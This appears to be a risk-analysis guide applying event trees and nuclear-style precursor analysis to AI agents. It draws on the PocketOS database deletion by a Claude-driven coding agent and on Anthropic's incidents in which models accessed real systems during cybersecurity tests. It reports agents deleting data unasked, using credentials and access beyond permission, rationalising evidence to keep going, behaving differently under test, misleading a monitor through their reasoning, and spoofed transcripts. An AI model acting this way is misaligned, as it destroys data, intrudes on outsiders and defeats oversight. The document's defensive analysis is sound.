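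An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If the operations agent is more careful when it seems to be in a test, 3,000 tasks without an unrequested deletion would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real work. The company should compare the test results with its production logs and treat a large difference as a reason to distrust the test.

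The company could also use OpenAI's method of matched tasks, giving the agent the same cleanup job with different descriptions, such as routine or urgent, and measuring how often it proposes an unrequested deletion under each. Suppose 10 per cent of tasks are urgent, and the agent proposes such a deletion in 0.55 per cent of urgent tasks and 0.05 per cent of others. The average is still 0.1 per cent, or ten proposals a year. If the share of urgent tasks doubled, the number would rise to 15, even with the same agent and safeguards.

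Urgency might also make the reviewer less careful. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which one condition can affect the probabilities of several events, can represent this. Jackson and colleagues note that such networks can incorporate new evidence as it arrives, but large ones are hard to calculate and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities. If there are only two kinds of situation, drawing an event tree for each is simpler.

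### When a tree is enough

An event tree is enough if the safeguards each act once, in a fixed order, and each branch's probability depends only on the initiating event and the earlier branches. A state model is needed if the agent can return to an earlier point, the danger depends on a running total, or the time spent in one condition changes what happens next.

Before building a state model for retries, the analyst can multiply the tree's result by the largest number of attempts the system allows. This gives an upper limit on the rate of failure if later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first. For the gate and Opus, five attempts give at most one unrestored deletion in 107 years, which just meets the company's target of one in 100 years. Six attempts raise the upper limit to one in 89 years, so the company would need a better estimate or a lower limit on attempts. The company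 could also close the task and suspend the agent's permissions after the first block, which would make the original tree valid.

If the agent's behaviour depends on the situation, the company needs separate rates for each situation, whichever model it uses. Where the company has no reliable rate, it should depend on protections that work regardless of how the agent behaves, such as a credential that can't delete the backups.

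## Checking the model against real incidents

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used a credential that could delete both live data and backups. It took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An event tree drawn beforehand helps only if it includes the sequence that occurs, so analysts can use real incidents to find the events and headings they are likely to leave out.

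### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published an account the next day. It gives this sequence:

1. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.
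3. It used an access token that someone had created for managing web domains.
4. The cloud provider, Railway, carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it.
5. The volume held the production database and its backups, so both disappeared. The newest backup PocketOS could then recover was three months old.

Railway has confirmed much of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the deletion ran immediately with no way to undo it. Abdelwahab adds that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Crane is the source for the credential problem, the token's original purpose and the age of the backup. The "confession" in Crane's title is weak evidence of why the agent acted, as is any model's written explanation.

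Reports differ on whether the data was recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes PocketOS rebuilding what it could by hand. Abdelwahab says Railway later recovered everything, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. The accounts may describe different days, as the OECD entry, which is AI-generated, dates from three days after the deletion.

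The restoration failed the example deployment's four-hour criterion, whichever account is right. If the company had defined only permanent loss as unsafe, full recovery would have made the incident a near miss.

| Safeguard | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Token limited to one project or environment | Present but optional: Railway offered narrower tokens, but this one covered the whole account |
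| Documentation warning that deletion is permanent | Present but advisory |
| Confirmation by a person | Absent on the route the agent used |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Absent on that route, although Railway's dashboard had it |
| Backups of the volume | Disabled by the initiating event |
| Railway's off-site disaster copies | Partly successful: by Railway's account they saved the data, but not within four hours |

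An analyst working for PocketOS in early April could easily have missed this sequence. The agent was working in a test environment, so losing test data might have seemed like the worst possible outcome. To find the real danger, the analyst would have had to list every credential the agent could reach, including those in forgotten files, and check what each one could delete.

The analyst might also have counted on the 48-hour delay, which Abdelwahab had described on Railway's blog before the incident. A test deletion through the programming interface (API) in an isolated project would have shown that the delay didn't apply to deletions made that way. The volume's backups should have had no success branch either, for the same reason as the shared backup in the example deployment.

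The off-site copies are a harder case. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the same API. A Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Anyone who read that reply would have had no basis for expecting Railway to recover the data. A carefully built tree would have ended in permanent loss. That was too pessimistic, but it would have given PocketOS a good reason to keep its own copy elsewhere.

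It would also be wrong to assume that the off-site copies will always work. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery. Railway replied that the case was very different, because its snapshot protected against deletion of the whole volume. The two kinds of deletion therefore need separate trees.

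Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and the delay also covers backups. This adds a recovery heading to the tree, "Does anyone undo the deletion within 48 hours?" PocketOS would probably have undone it in time, because Crane knew about the loss within a day.

The delay doesn't limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab says Railway will reconsider how it presents the choice of access levels, and there is some evidence that customers found it unclear. When sungkhum asked about the incident in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply said that keys with limited access would be nice to have, although Railway already offered them.

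The recovery procedure can also cause losses, which belong in the backup's fault tree. According to Railway's documentation, restoring a backup removes any newer ones, so staff who choose the wrong date may destroy a better copy.

### Test systems that weren't isolated

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four began as cybersecurity tests, in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

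According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection until a review in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions. The earliest incident happened in January but was not discovered until August.

The models had evidence that the systems were real, and they handled it differently.

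| Model | Response to the evidence | What Anthropic found about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained it away as part of a simulation | In replays, an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet ended the original plan every time, but in 22% the model looked for a simulated alternative |
| Internal research model | Ran tests, then wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet | It stopped after recognising a real company, but did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point |
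| Claude Opus 4.7 | Accepted that the target was real but assumed it had permission | In replays, an explicit note that access was prohibited stopped all further contact |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated the systems as part of the exercise | It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work |

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards continuing. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1 per cent of it as real. Anthropic made these findings about its own models, and it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation.

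A tree drawn before the tests might have had no heading for isolation, because the analyst would have treated it as a fact about the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on isolation. The corrected tree would start with "Is the environment connected to the internet?" and follow the "yes" branch through the model's own restraint, a live monitor and a working way to stop.

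Risk calculations should account for the fact that many runs can share one faulty connection. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 runs in an environment that has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly connected, and a wrongly connected model harms an outside system in 1 per cent of runs. The expected number of incidents is 0.1 whether the connection is set up once or afresh for each run. If it is set up afresh each time, there is about a 10 per cent chance of at least one incident. If all the runs share one setting, there is a 1 per cent chance of about ten incidents. Because the runs share the setting, they test it only once, even if all 1,000 are uneventful.

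Because the same partner built all four tests, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem with how the tests were supplied rather than four independent model failures.

The branch for the model's restraint would represent a weak safeguard. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder to stay within the task was the latest message, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A reliable way to exit the task looks more promising. When researchers gave the internal model a command to end an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its original target.

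The monitor's branch also depends on the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The same faulty reasoning can therefore be a common cause of failure in both the model's restraint and the monitor.

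Anthropic now tells partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, check that the task is solvable, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live. It also wants prompts to give instructions, such as "do not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false.

### Learning from accidents that nearly happened

PocketOS and Anthropic learned about their missing safeguards after real harm had occurred. Nuclear regulators also study accident precursors, events in which some safeguards fail but a later one holds. In 1978, the outside committee that praised the *Reactor Safety Study*'s methodology recommended studying these events, and the NRC set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

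NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If an initiating event has occurred, such as a loss of outside electricity, the analyst treats it and any observed failures as certain, then calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. If equipment was broken but was not needed during that time, the analyst calculates how much the chance of core damage rose while it was out of service.

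An event generally counts as a precursor if the estimated chance of core damage is at least one in a million, although some initiating events have a higher threshold. The NRC calls a precursor significant if the chance is at least one in 1,000. In February 1996, a transformer at the Catawba power station short-circuited during a storm, and a reactor lost its outside electricity supply. An emergency generator started but failed to connect, and operators took 2 hours and 25 minutes to connect it. The core was undamaged, but the NRC put the chance of damage at 2 in 1,000.

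Most reports turn out to be minor. In NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts screened 165 reports, examined 24 more closely and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection. Two of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024 accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, which a simple count would not show.

The company can do the same calculation for the rule gate and Opus, using the probabilities already in its tree.

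| Observed event | Expected per year | Chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gate fails, Opus blocks | 1.27 | 9% × 30% × 5% = 0.13% |
| Gate and Opus fail, reviewer rejects | 0.0875 | 30% × 5% = 1.5% |
| Reviewer fails too, backup works | 0.0356 | 5% |

Even the lowest value in the table exceeds the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor. That threshold reflects the harm from a damaged reactor, so the company needs its own. It might investigate every event above 1 per cent, which would include any dangerous action that gets past both automated checks.

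The NRC also looks for failures that overlap in time. If a generator fails its monthly test, it may have been unusable since its last successful test, and another generator may have been out for maintenance during that month. Suppose the company's backup fails a drill in June after passing one in March, and staff find that it had been unusable throughout. The chance of an unrestored deletion in those three months was about 0.9 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent with a working backup. If the reviewer rejected a dangerous deletion in May, that event's score rises from 1.5 to 30 per cent, because the reviewer was the only remaining safeguard against permanent loss.

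### When the count contradicts the tree

The tree for the gate and Opus predicts that 0.125 dangerous actions a year will reach the reviewer. If these events are independent, the chance of three or more in one year is

$$1 - e^{-0.125}\left(1 + 0.125 + \frac{0.125^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.0003,$$

or about 3 in 10,000. One such event would be unremarkable, with a chance of about 12 per cent. After three, the company should revise the model even if the reviewer rejected them all.

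The company can't tell from the low probability alone which number is wrong. The 0.125 depends partly on the assumption of ten dangerous proposals a year. If there were actually 100 a year, three or more would reach the reviewer in about 13 per cent of years. The company can use the rest of the log to help find the error.

| What else the log shows | Likely error | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| About 240 dangerous proposals that year | The agent proposes deletions far more often than assumed | Reduce its permissions or change the model |
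| About ten proposals | The gate and Opus both miss more than 1.25% of the agent's real mistakes | Add similar actions to the tests and find a different kind of check |
| Three attempts at the same deletion | The events are not independent | Count one initiating event and add retries to the model |

In the first two cases, the company should recalculate the losses straight away. At three dangerous requests a year, it would expect one unrestored deletion in 22 years. But a count of three gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 requests a year, so the expected rate could be anywhere from one deletion in 108 years to one in 8. Only the lowest rates in that range meet the company's target of one in 100 years.

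The company can discover a mistake much sooner by counting proposals before any safeguard acts than by waiting for three events to reach the reviewer. If the assumed ten proposals a year is right, the chance of four or more in one month is about 1 per cent. If the real frequency is 100 a year, the chance is about 97 per cent. The company should choose such thresholds in advance, because someone who searches enough months and categories will eventually find a surprising count by chance.

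### What to log

These checks need records that connect each proposal with everything that happened to it.

| Record | What it lets the company check |
|---|---|
| Every proposed action, including blocked ones, with the task and attempt number | Frequency of initiating events, and retries |
| Each safeguard's input, verdict, time and version | Conditional failure probabilities |
| A person's later judgement of whether the action was dangerous | Misses and false alarms |
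| Changes recorded by the database and cloud provider | Actions that bypassed the safeguards |
| Network connections | Whether an isolated system really was isolated |
| Credentials within the agent's reach, and what each one permits | New initiating events and shared causes |
| Requests per reviewer, decision times and results on planted cases | The reviewer's failure rate |
| Dates and results of backup drills | How long a failed backup may have been unusable |

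People can't label all 10,000 tasks, but they can label everything a safeguard stopped, every deletion that ran and a random sample of the rest.

The agent must not be able to edit these records. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined in another case were spoofed. Records from the network and the cloud provider provide a separate check.

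Even complete logs are useful only if someone searches them properly. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 runs selected by an AI-assisted search, which missed the group containing the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity.

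### When to repeat the analysis

Some changes should trigger a new analysis before anything goes wrong.

Earlier counts go out of date when the agent or the judge gets a new model version. In Anthropic's simulated version of the cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. A newer model isn't safer in every situation. In replays of one incident, Opus 5 backed away less often than the model originally involved.

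A new tool may create another way to cause the same harm, so adding one calls for a new search for initiating events as well as the usual test deletions.

**A new permission or credential** needs the same treatment, even if staff create it for an unrelated job. A token for managing web domains would have looked harmless on a list of tools, but checking its access level would have shown that it could delete the production database.

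A change in the reviewer's workload can make the measured failure rate out of date. The reviewer now receives 40 requests a day, so the company might repeat the planted tests if the monthly average exceeds 50. A large fall in requests also calls for new tests, because the mix of cases may have changed.

Suppliers can also change the tree. A customer who analysed Railway's API before the PocketOS incident would now need to add the 48-hour delay to it. Anyone who relies on that delay should keep testing that it still applies to every route the agent can use.
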